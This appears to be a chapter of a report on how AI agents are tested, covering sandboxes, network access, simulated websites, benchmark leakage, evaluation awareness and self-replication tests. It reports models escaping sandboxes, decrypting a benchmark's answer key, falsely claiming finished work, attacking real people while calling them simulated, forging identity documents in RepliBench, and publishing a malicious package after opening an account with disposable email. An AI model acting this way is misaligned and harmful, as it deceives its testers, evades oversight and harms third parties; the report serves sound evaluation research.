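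OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If most of those tasks reject correct solutions, a model solving them honestly could not score much above 70%, so a score of 87% would be a warning sign that the model had not solved some tasks honestly.

### When the environment causes the failure

A poor environment can also make a capable model fail. A required package may be missing, a tool may return garbled output, or the machine may run out of memory before the model finishes. In a log, these failures can look much like the model's own mistakes.

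Testers can check whether resource limits are affecting a model's score by giving it more resources than it should need and seeing whether the score changes. In one experiment summarised by ZenML, Anthropic ran a command-line benchmark at six resource settings and found a gap of six percentage points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly removed spurious failures. Beyond that, more memory may let a model use methods it couldn't otherwise run, so memory should then be treated as a granted resource, like tools or network access.

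For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, the maintainers ran the tasks with generous limits on time, processing power and memory, then picked settings that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that models refused to do. Any change to the agent's environment now requires new runs, because scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

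A limit that is generous for one model or set of tasks can be too tight for another. The maintainers found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the limits on time and output. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Anthropic reports that the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on each task in FrontierSWE, a set of very long engineering tasks, so with an eight-hour limit their scores would depend on speed as much as ability.

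How a tester prepares files also affects scores. On a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic found that models scored much lower when they had to read the original PDFs instead of extracted text. Safeguards can also lower scores. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, even though both use the same underlying model.

METR's *Resources* warns that testers will underestimate a model if they miss a limitation that would have been easy to fix, and overestimate it if they excuse a real failure as spurious. Testers can check for problems with the setup by having a person, or a program known to be correct, complete the task in exactly the same environment. If that works, a missing package or broken tool is less likely to explain the model's failure, though the environment may still have blocked a different, reasonable approach that the model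 tried.

### Containers, virtual machines and isolation

A model with a shell can damage the machine it runs on, by accident or otherwise, so testers put it in a sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs their own set of files and a restricted view of the machine, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. Containers start quickly and use few resources, which suits tests with thousands of runs. Virtual machines use more resources but generally isolate the model better, because a flaw in the shared kernel could let a program escape from a container. For the same reason, giving the model administrator rights is riskier in a container than in a virtual machine.

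The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, develops free evaluation software called Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* adds support for both kinds of sandbox and recommends virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. The accompanying guidance rates isolation separately in three respects:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code.
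- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to, or compromising, the machine that runs it.
- **Network:** what the model can contact outside the sandbox, including the internet.

Separate ratings are useful because a test can be strict in one respect and loose in another. A model with a full shell in a virtual machine without internet access has open tooling, a well-protected host and a closed network. A model with only a web-browsing tool may have limited tooling, a less protected host and an open network. Calling both tests "sandboxed" would hide these differences.

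In Inspect, the model and the evaluation software stay outside the sandbox, and the software sends commands into it when the model requests them. This protects the software and the records from whatever happens inside. But other tools may operate outside the sandbox even when the shell is inside it. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that tool calls run in the main evaluation process, while work such as shell commands often needs a separate environment. A tester therefore has to check where each tool does its work.

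A tool listed as read-only may still let a model run code outside the sandbox. In internal testing, Anthropic found that if a tool for reading web pages accepted any address a model composed, the model could use it to run its own code on outside services. The testers then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

Sandboxes can also have flaws. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident the company rated as low severity. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of whether agents can break out of containers. As models get better at escaping, a container that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor.

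### Why code execution rarely comes without a network

A single package installation command can use all three grants, even though they are rated separately. The usual command downloads software from a public online repository, so it needs network access. It may also need administrator rights, and it can run code from the package on the machine.

A tester who wants a closed network can install the likely packages in advance, as Anthropic did with standard libraries for Chartography and BenchCAD. This is safer, but it limits the model to software the tester thought of, and the choice of packages may hint at the intended solution. The tester can instead provide a local copy of an approved package collection, which gives the model more choice without direct internet access. If the model fails in either setup, the tester needs to check whether it tried to get a package that a normal user could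 have installed.

A sandbox may also need a connection to the model itself. Inspect avoids this by keeping the model outside the sandbox, but some agent software runs inside and has to contact the model from there. AISI tested one such program, OpenClaw, in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal relays to language models. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. Some of the clues came from domain names in the network settings, which the agent could read with the tools it already had.

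Desktop tests often need internet access because many everyday programs are online. OSWorld 2.0 has an offline version, which OpenAI used for Astra, but it contains only the tasks that work without the internet.

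## Live internet, filtered access and simulated websites

OSWorld 2.0 loses tasks when it runs offline because much ordinary work happens on other organisations' computers. To keep these tasks, a tester can connect the agent to the live internet, filter the connection, or build imitation websites inside the sandbox. The choice affects the test's results as well as its safety. In one comparison, the same agent scored almost 19 percentage points higher on copies of websites than on the originals.

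### From no network to full access

There are roughly seven levels of network access.

| Access | What a test can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| None | What the model can do with its memory and the files on the machine | Any ability to look things up or use online services |
| Package downloads only | Whether it can find and install suitable public software | Whether it can research a problem |
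| Allowlist | How well it uses the services the tester expected it to need | Whether it can find a service the tester didn't think of |
| Simulated websites | Whole tasks on familiar kinds of site, including orders, messages and deletions | How it copes with bot checks, strangers and unfamiliar sites |
| Recorded pages | Whether it finds information or picks the right next click | How it recovers from a wrong turn |
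| Reading the live web | Open-ended research with current information | Whether it can register, buy, publish or negotiate |
| Sending and posting on the live web | Whole tasks, including other people's responses | How much of the result was due to luck or to conditions on the day |

These levels can't be strictly ranked by how much they let an agent do. A simulated shop lets an agent place an order, but read-only access to a real shop does not. An allowlist can also be much broader than it looks. GitHub is a natural site to allow in a programming test, but it holds discussions and benchmark answers as well as software, and anyone with an account can post there.

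Recorded pages are the most restrictive way to test browsing. According to *WebForge* (2026), the Mind2Web benchmark has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites and tests agents on saved pages, scoring whether they predict each action correctly. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, object that an agent in this kind of test can only follow the route an annotator recorded. The test therefore can't show whether another route would have worked.

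### Why read-only access is hard to enforce

Reading the web and writing to it carry very different risks. An agent with read access can gather information, and write access also lets it open accounts, spend money and contact people. In the earlier example of putting a program on a server, every step except writing the program involves sending something to someone else's computer. A test with read access alone would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the model could finish the job.

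Browsers mostly use GET requests, which ask for a page, and POST requests, which send data such as a completed form. A tester who allows GET and blocks POST can't be sure that internet access is read-only, because websites don't have to follow the convention that a GET request changes nothing important on the server.

*REAL*, a set of simulated websites (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025), lets an agent erase everything it has done on a site by visiting an address that ends in "/clear". Some agents also submit their answers by visiting a final address that contains the answer. To a filter, both actions can look like ordinary page visits. Links on real sites that confirm a subscription or cancel a booking can work the same way. An agent can also leak information by putting it in a search query or in the address of a page it requests.

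Blocking POST requests can also stop legitimate reading, because some sites use POST for searches. A tester could instead serve saved pages, or let the agent open only addresses that have already appeared in the run, as Anthropic did with its page-reading tool. But saved pages go out of date, and a link from an earlier page may still trigger an action when the agent opens it. A test record that describes access as "read-only" should therefore state which technical limits were in place.

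### Copies of websites

In 2023, *WebArena* introduced a set of self-contained websites for testing agents. Its developers avoided live sites because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes would have made comparisons between systems unfair. They built the sites with the kind of open-source software many real sites use, and imported data from real sites. *WebForge* gives the original success rates on *WebArena*'s 812 tasks as 14% for GPT-4 and 78% for people.

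REAL followed in 2025 with copies of 11 popular services, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. Its 112 tasks include booking a stay at the last place the user stayed in London and messaging the landlord about it. Garg and colleagues fixed all the data and dates so that every run starts from the same conditions. They can also deliberately add slow connections or errors, which nobody outside the company can do with a real service. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page now lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 75%, but that page covers 233 items, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

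These scores are weak evidence of how agents would perform on real sites, because REAL removes some of the main obstacles. Agents start already logged in, and the copies have no CAPTCHAs or bot detection. Having to log in is enough to lower scores. *WebHarbor* (2026), a later project that built copies of 153 websites, ran four small models on part of WebArena with automatic login switched off and the passwords in the instructions. Their scores fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, though none had to obtain an account.

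### Scores on live websites

Xue and colleagues tested agents on live sites with a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They gave each agent a starting page, told it not to use Google Search, and had at least two people judge every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 with computer control completed 56%. The other four agents scored around 30%. Operator and one of those four, Browser Use, had reportedly scored close to 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager.

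WebVoyager also uses live websites, but its tasks were easier and its grading more lenient, which explains the difference. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google and opened a result but did nothing further on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, against 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to accept false statements in an agent's final answer.

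*WebHarbor* compares copies and originals more directly, reporting scores for four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on its own copies of those sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

The four agents finish in the same order on live sites and on the copies, which *WebHarbor* takes as evidence that copies are reliable for ranking. Four agents can finish in 24 possible orders, so a match would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which makes this decent evidence about ranking. But the gaps between agents change. GPT-5.1 is 10.5 points behind the larger Qwen model on live sites and only 1.7 points behind on the copies, so no fixed discount would turn a score on copies into a score on the live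 web.

*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on copies to fewer outdated tasks and fewer blocked pages, but blocking may not explain the whole difference. The smaller Qwen model's live score of 52.6% also appears in another of the project's tables, which excludes trials spoiled by obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. If both tables report the same result, the copies were probably easier for that model in other ways. A copy may lack some of the plausible wrong options found on a real site, or reveal the answer through its interface.

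Building a good copy also takes a lot of work. *WebHarbor* used AI coding agents to write the sites and people to check them. The project took 57 contributors about five months. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. A tester who didn't check for these problems could mistake a failure caused by a broken button for a weakness in the model.

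*WebHarbor* provides good evidence that skills learned on copies of websites carry over to real sites. It trained a small model entirely on its copies and compared it with a model that had the same starting point but trained on live websites. The model trained on copies scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager tasks, against 74.1% for the other, and 70.4% against 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. These figures leave out invalid trials, so they show that the model could use real pages once it reached them, but not that it could get past a site that was trying to keep it out.

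Tasks on copied websites may also be becoming too easy to test the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on *WebHarbor*'s 306 test tasks when an AI judge assessed the runs and 87% when a script checked them.

### Blocked and changing pages

Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web in 2025. Even so, *WebHarbor* found in 2026 that bot detection blocked about 38% of the benchmark's tasks. More sites may now block agents, or the result may depend on the tester's network and browser. In either case, two laboratories could get very different scores for the same agent on the same benchmark.

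A tester has to decide how to count tasks on which websites block the agent. Suppose sites block an agent on 38% of tasks and it completes 70% of the rest. It scores 70% if the tester excludes the blocked tasks and 43% if the tester counts them as failures. This choice may partly explain why published results differ. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, while *WebHarbor*'s table, which excludes invalid trials, lists it at 57.7%. The scaffolds may also have differed.

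As with phone checks, how to count blocked tasks depends on whether the test measures the ability to use websites or to operate without a sponsor. Reporting the results under both ways of counting, along with the number of blocked tasks, takes no extra work and avoids having to choose between them.

Pages also change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were either no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. *WebForge* cites a separate check in which 12% of sampled tasks had expired within a year. *WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date. Xue and colleagues plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will come from slightly different tests.

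Changes to live websites affect some tasks more than others. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tests tedious work, such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages. It uses WebArena's simulated sites because product listings and review counts on real sites change too often to keep the correct answers up to date. *TimeWarp* (2026) builds several versions of the same simulated sites, so a tester can see how an agent copes with a redesign and still repeat the experiment.

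A copy of a website doesn't guarantee repeatability if someone else hosts it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) selected tasks from existing benchmarks but dropped 12 live ones because the site blocked automated access or didn't load. It also dropped three tasks from the REAL benchmark because REAL's imitation of Amazon was unreachable from the developers' network.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate both reproducibility and external validity, meaning that results hold under real conditions. Testing on live sites gives better external validity than testing on copies, but the results are harder to reproduce. A tester who uses live sites can at least save every page the agent saw, so that others can check the result even if they can't repeat the run.

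### Finding the answers online

An agent with live search can also look up the answers to many benchmarks, because they are on the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In some runs, the agent worked out its own answer, found the official one, and switched.

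Agents might do well on those questions simply because they are easy, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The effect on a whole benchmark is small. If 3.4% of the questions leak and blocking the leak lowers accuracy on those by 15 percentage points, the total score changes by about half a point. Half a point could still affect which of two close models comes first on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

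Han and colleagues then compared agents with full search, no search, search without Hugging Face, search of Hugging Face only, and search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release. The strongest agent scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with full search as with none. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. The date limit also lowered scores, so newer pages were helping, and some of them may have repeated the benchmark's answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, none of these changes made much difference.

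Some benchmarks leak much more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six sets of medical questions, many of which appear on exam-preparation sites and forums. The agent could find the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, assuming that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, which may not be true.

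BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions that require long searches across many sites. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model worked out that it was in a test, identified the test as BrowseComp, and decrypted the answer key. Encryption keeps a search engine from showing the answers by accident, but it is weaker protection against an agent that can look for the decryption key and run code.

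The leaks had little effect on the published scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of BrowseComp. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 flagged questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. So most of these models' BrowseComp successes don't seem to come from leaks that the check could detect. But a model that can recognise a benchmark and find its answers could do the same on a test where more of the answers are accessible.

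A high score on a search benchmark can also come from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without search or browsing tools, and MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. A run without network access is therefore useful even when the tester cares about online work, because it shows how much of the score depends on the network. *LiveBrowseComp* keeps adding questions about recent events, which models are less likely to have learned in training.

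Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish leaks during training from answers that a model acquires during the test. A benchmark's designers can check for training leaks when they release it, but they can't certify that the model won't acquire answers in a later run, because that depends on which model ran, what it could reach and what it did. The model might find an answer in the project files, as in Cursor's audit, on the web, or behind a barrier that it breaks through. Angulo and colleagues recommend reading the record of each run. They don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a control, because it relies on the tested system to obey.

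### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues accept many of the disadvantages of live access in exchange for realism. In 2026 they proposed the term "open-world evaluations" for long, messy tasks in real settings, which testers study by reading a few runs closely. The App Store experiment was their first. They list five features that separate such evaluations from ordinary benchmarks:

- The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
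- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many connected steps.
- There are only a few tasks, often just one.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- The testers rely mainly on a detailed reading of the logs, not on a single score.

An evaluation doesn't need to have all five. Kapoor and colleagues include an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a C compiler inside a sandbox, because it was one very long task that people followed closely.

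The argument for this method is that a benchmark needs tasks that a tester can specify exactly and a computer can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. Benchmarks can also understate what models can do, because testers can't spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks or step in every time an agent meets a CAPTCHA. If the aim is early warning of what agents may soon do routinely, one expensive success can be more informative than an average over cheap attempts.

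In the App Store experiment, Apple took ten days to approve the app. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent gave this job to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A simulated App Store that approved the app immediately would have hidden both the expense and the agent's way of reducing it.

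The logs also show that Apple's approval is a limited measure of success. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded a complete success, even though the published app has a sound switch that does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors.

The main weakness is the very small number of runs. An agent that can do the task only 5% of the time might still succeed on a single attempt, so one success shows that the task is possible but gives little evidence of how reliably the agent can do it. One run on each of two models also can't show which is better. The internet changes too, so a repeat a year later would be a different test, and the agent might find a description of the first one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the method as an addition to benchmarks. The International Network calls it an "emerging field" and leaves it outside the scope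 of its guidance.

Besides careful records of human help, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs and doing dry runs. Their own two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, found several faults in the setup. They also recommend having a second system watch the agent during the run. Reading logs later is enough for scoring, but too late to stop a message from being sent. In their own experiment, nobody noticed the invented phone number until afterwards, and in a separate project called AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

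### Models that notice the test

A simulated website can also affect a score by making the model suspect that it is being tested. *WebHarbor*'s copies are detailed, but a model might still notice an odd address, a frozen date or a shop with no new reviews. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness".

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may look artificial, or the task may be one the model would expect only in a test. To tell these apart, AISI took tasks from its staff's everyday use of a programming agent and ran them again inside its test software. If a model becomes more suspicious there, the environment must be responsible, because the task is the same. A better copy of a website can reduce suspicion caused by the environment, but not suspicion caused by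 the task. Asking a model to copy itself to a new server, for example, would look like a test even on the live internet.

More realistic tests seem to arouse less suspicion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional tests. On three measures, signs of test awareness were at most 2.6 times as common in the simulated conversations as in real use. The traditional tests had substantially higher rates.

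It is less certain whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave models potentially dangerous tasks in which they answered questions about robots or controlled simulated ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of the time when it didn't. This gap is consistent with models behaving better when they think someone is watching, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of this awareness on outcomes, and in one run the model identified the simulation, considered refusing, and then acted unsafely anyway.

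Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which artificially changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models, and another in which adding or removing written remarks about being in a test had little or no effect on answers. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes work on Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero when testers made the environment more realistic and gave the model fewer nudges to misbehave. In that case the artificial test made the model look worse, but because the testers changed two things, realism may not explain the whole drop.

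Models can also mistake reality for a simulation, which is more dangerous. AISI investigated this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test in July 2026 and described them as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 edits.

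This suggests that a mistaken belief about simulation wasn't the whole cause. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model may have been using the idea of a simulation to justify what it was already doing. One of its reasons for thinking the target was artificial was that the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real programmers have. Years of tests on imitation websites may not have caused this habit, but a model that often encounters simulated people in training and testing has some reason to suspect that the next person is simulated too.

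Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it knew its alignment might be under test. Simulation may therefore become less useful for measuring the behaviour of the newest models just as testers need it more.

The problem is smaller for a test of ability. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated, and argue that publishing the app demonstrates the capability whether or not the agent knew this. That is right about successes, but failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a model can complete a purchase 80% of the time but gives up in a random quarter of runs because it thinks the shop is fake. It would score 60%, and the tester would underestimate its ability unless the logs recorded why it stopped.

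A simulated site can also produce successes that the model wouldn't achieve in reality. A model might invent a name and address on a registration page it believes is fake, but refuse to do so on a real one. The run would still show that the model could fill in the form, but not that it would do so on a real company's site, which matters if the tester is trying to predict what an agent will do.

### What simulation can and cannot replace

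When a test is about operating a website, a simulated copy is a good substitute for the real site and usually the better choice for comparing models. The agent can order goods, delete files and send messages without affecting anyone, and the tester can repeat the run hundreds of times. The tester can also make a product sell out halfway through a purchase, which may happen too rarely on a live site to test reliably.

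Simulated websites are a poor substitute for the live internet when the obstacle comes from outside the page. In the earlier five-step server task, the model had a 7% chance of finishing on the live internet, mostly because of the phone check. If the tester used copies of the websites without bot checks, as REAL does, and this also removed the phone check, the model would finish 34% of the time with no improvement in ability.

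A simulated web can also underestimate a model's chance of success. When the model in that example could look for a free host, its chance on the live internet rose to about 30%. A simulation with one hosting company and a realistic phone check would put it back at 7%, because the free host would be missing. Testers can add known obstacles to a simulation, but they can't easily add all the alternatives that exist on the real web.

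Other people's reactions are also hard to simulate. A tester can use another AI model to play a support worker or an app reviewer. This would show whether the agent can hold a sensible conversation, but not how long a real reviewer takes, whether real staff would become suspicious, or whether they would answer at all.

Testers can close some of the gap without letting an agent post on live sites. They could let it research on the real web but send its forms and messages to a copy, and limit page visits that might themselves trigger an action. This would show whether the agent could find the free host and fill in the registration form correctly, but not whether the host would accept it. Testers could also run some of the harmless tasks on both the copy and the original to estimate roughly how far that agent's scores differ. *WebHarbor*'s results suggest that each agent needs its own comparison,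 since the gap for GPT-5.1 was more than four times the gap for Orchard-4B.

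## Accounts, credentials and identities

A hosting company may refuse a correctly completed registration form because it requires proof of the applicant's identity. A tester can get the model past this obstacle by giving it a login, but a single login can supply a credential, an account, a legal identity and a reputation. If the tester records only "account provided", readers can't tell which of these the model had, or which it could have got for itself.

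### What comes with a login

A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use an account or service. An account is the service's record of a customer, including their data, settings and permissions. A legal identity is the real person or firm that accepts the service's terms and is responsible for the bills. A reputation is the trust other people place in an account because of its past activity.

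One account can have several credentials. In the App Store experiment, the agent couldn't find its login but got in with a stored key. A stranger who copies a leaked token can also use the account, and the service will still treat the owner as the customer.

Reputation usually takes the longest to acquire. A model with a new GitHub account can propose a change to a software project, but the maintainers have no history to judge it by. They would probably be less suspicious of the same change from an account with years of good contributions. A tester who lends a model such an account therefore gives it a reputation it couldn't have built during the test, even if it could have registered a new account in five minutes.

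An agent's account, credentials and identity can come from different places. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, now lets AI agents open accounts, buy domain names and put software online. The user first signs in to Stripe, a payment company, which vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then creates the account and issues a token that the agent can use. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can do nearly everything else. A model that opens an account this way hasn't passed an identity check itself, because it relies on the user's existing relationship with Stripe.

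The checks vary a great deal between services.

| Type of service | What an account opens | Checks a new customer may meet |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Confirmation messages, which most other services require | Anything from no check to a phone number |
| Code repositories and package registries | Publishing software that other people may install | An email address and a test for bots |
| Cloud services | Renting servers and storage | An email address, a phone number and a means of payment |
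| Banking and payments | Holding and sending money | An identity document and a matching photograph |

Email is an important grant because a model uses it to register for most other services. The "know your customer" (KYC) checks that banks and payment companies run are usually the hardest registration checks to pass.

### The tester's four options

A tester can provide an account in the tester's own name, provide a disposable account, simulate the service, or provide nothing.

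| Option | What the result can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Account in the tester's own name | How well the model uses the service | The model can reach the tester's data and damage the tester's reputation |
| Disposable test account | How well the model uses the service as a new customer | The service may restrict new accounts, or close them |
| Simulated service with a fake identity check | Whether the model can carry out the steps of registration | A real service might reject what the simulation accepts |
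| Nothing | Whether the model can find its own way to an account | The model may fail early, or deceive a real company |

For most tests of how well a model uses a service, a disposable account is the better of the two kinds of real account because it contains nothing the test doesn't need. It should still name the organisation running the test. ARC gave GPT-4 a false name in 2023, so the tester had begun the deception before the model wrote anything. If a service allows new customers only a few messages or servers, the tester also has to check that these limits didn't cause a failure.

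The effect of granting a model no accounts depends on its network access. A model in a sealed sandbox can't get an account, but one on the live internet can try, so a tester who withholds accounts there has in effect chosen to test whether the model can acquire them.

### RepliBench and the simulated identity check

AISI chose simulation for RepliBench, its 2025 suite of self-replication tests. The *RepliBench* announcement describes 20 families of tasks but lists the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

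AISI used a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works backwards to everything needed to produce it. This gave four abilities:

- **Obtaining weights:** extracting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a controlled environment. In one task family, the agent must copy a set of weights to another server past security measures such as encryption.
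- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power to run copies. The tasks include registering for Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text-message verification, and passing a KYC check.
- **Replicating onto compute:** setting up a working copy on a new machine. In the hardest-sounding example, the copy must then be able to do the same.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to the new machines and avoiding a return to human control. One task is to build software for controlling a whole network of machines.

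The tasks ran in a sandbox, and AISI used imitations of outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, wherever it could. For the KYC check, the agent had to create a fake identity card and a selfie showing the same invented person, then use them to fool a simple verification system.

AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time will pass about half the time. These scores are useful for warning about what models might manage with repeated attempts, but they don't show that the models were reliable.

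The models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting a server of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the know-your-customer (KYC) check. Many drew a crude ID card with a Python graphics library, while others used an image generator or combined the two. AISI concluded that models would struggle to get into the traditional financial system without human help.

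That conclusion was reasonable in early 2025, but the failures came more from generating images than from planning or judgement. AISI expected scores to rise substantially because better image generators had come out after it ran the test. Even a pass would be limited evidence, since a real bank may check a document against official records or ask the applicant to move in front of a camera.

AISI also found failures that had little to do with ability. Some models claimed to have finished without doing anything, ignored parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. A fake identity check is especially likely to produce refusals, because passing it requires something that looks like fraud.

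### Where the results stand now

AISI's latest published RepliBench scores appear to be from the third quarter of 2025, before any of the models in the 2026 incidents were released. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families. On those 11, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are averages over ten attempts at each task, a stricter measure than pass@10.

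Models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI warned that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The report gives no separate score for the KYC check, so it doesn't show whether newer models can pass it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports replication tests with and without granted credentials. In one version, the agent received a username, a password and administrator rights on a second machine, and had to copy its own setup there. In another, it received only the address of a web application and had to break in. The researchers then chained these attacks across machines in different places, with a different type of security flaw at each stage. Each new copy received the same instructions and attacked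 the next machine.

The version with a password tests only whether the agent can copy itself. The chain also tests whether it can obtain a credential or some other way in, and it involves no registration form or identity check. AISI argues that models that can't do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate themselves, at least under AISI's breakdown of the problem. But if an agent can take over computers instead of renting them, failing the KYC check is much weaker evidence that it can't spread.

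### How Mythos 5 opened a registry account

The best evidence about obtaining a real account comes from a test designed for another purpose. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise that should have been isolated from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and needed an account to do so.

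Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that needed an email address to open a PyPI account. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It then found a free email provider that let it register, and used that address to open the PyPI account.

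Anthropic later published a numbered timeline of the model's 1,881 actions. The model searched for an email provider from about action 85 to action 300, then for a phone number and money until about action 560. It tried credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. The email provider it eventually found offers disposable addresses, and PyPI had not blocked the provider's domain. The model published the package at around action 1,395.

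A tester who had stopped the run after 560 actions would have recorded that the model couldn't get past the phone check. The result depended on how long the model could keep trying as well as on its abilities. Anthropic reports that the runs in this incident and three similar ones took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit might have ended this run before it succeeded.

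Opening the account also depended on one gap in PyPI's defences. If a registry blocks 98% of disposable email domains, a model that tries 50 of them at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. A model doesn't tire, so it can easily make that many attempts. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would succeed, but it does show that the model could open the account without a phone number, money or a legal identity.

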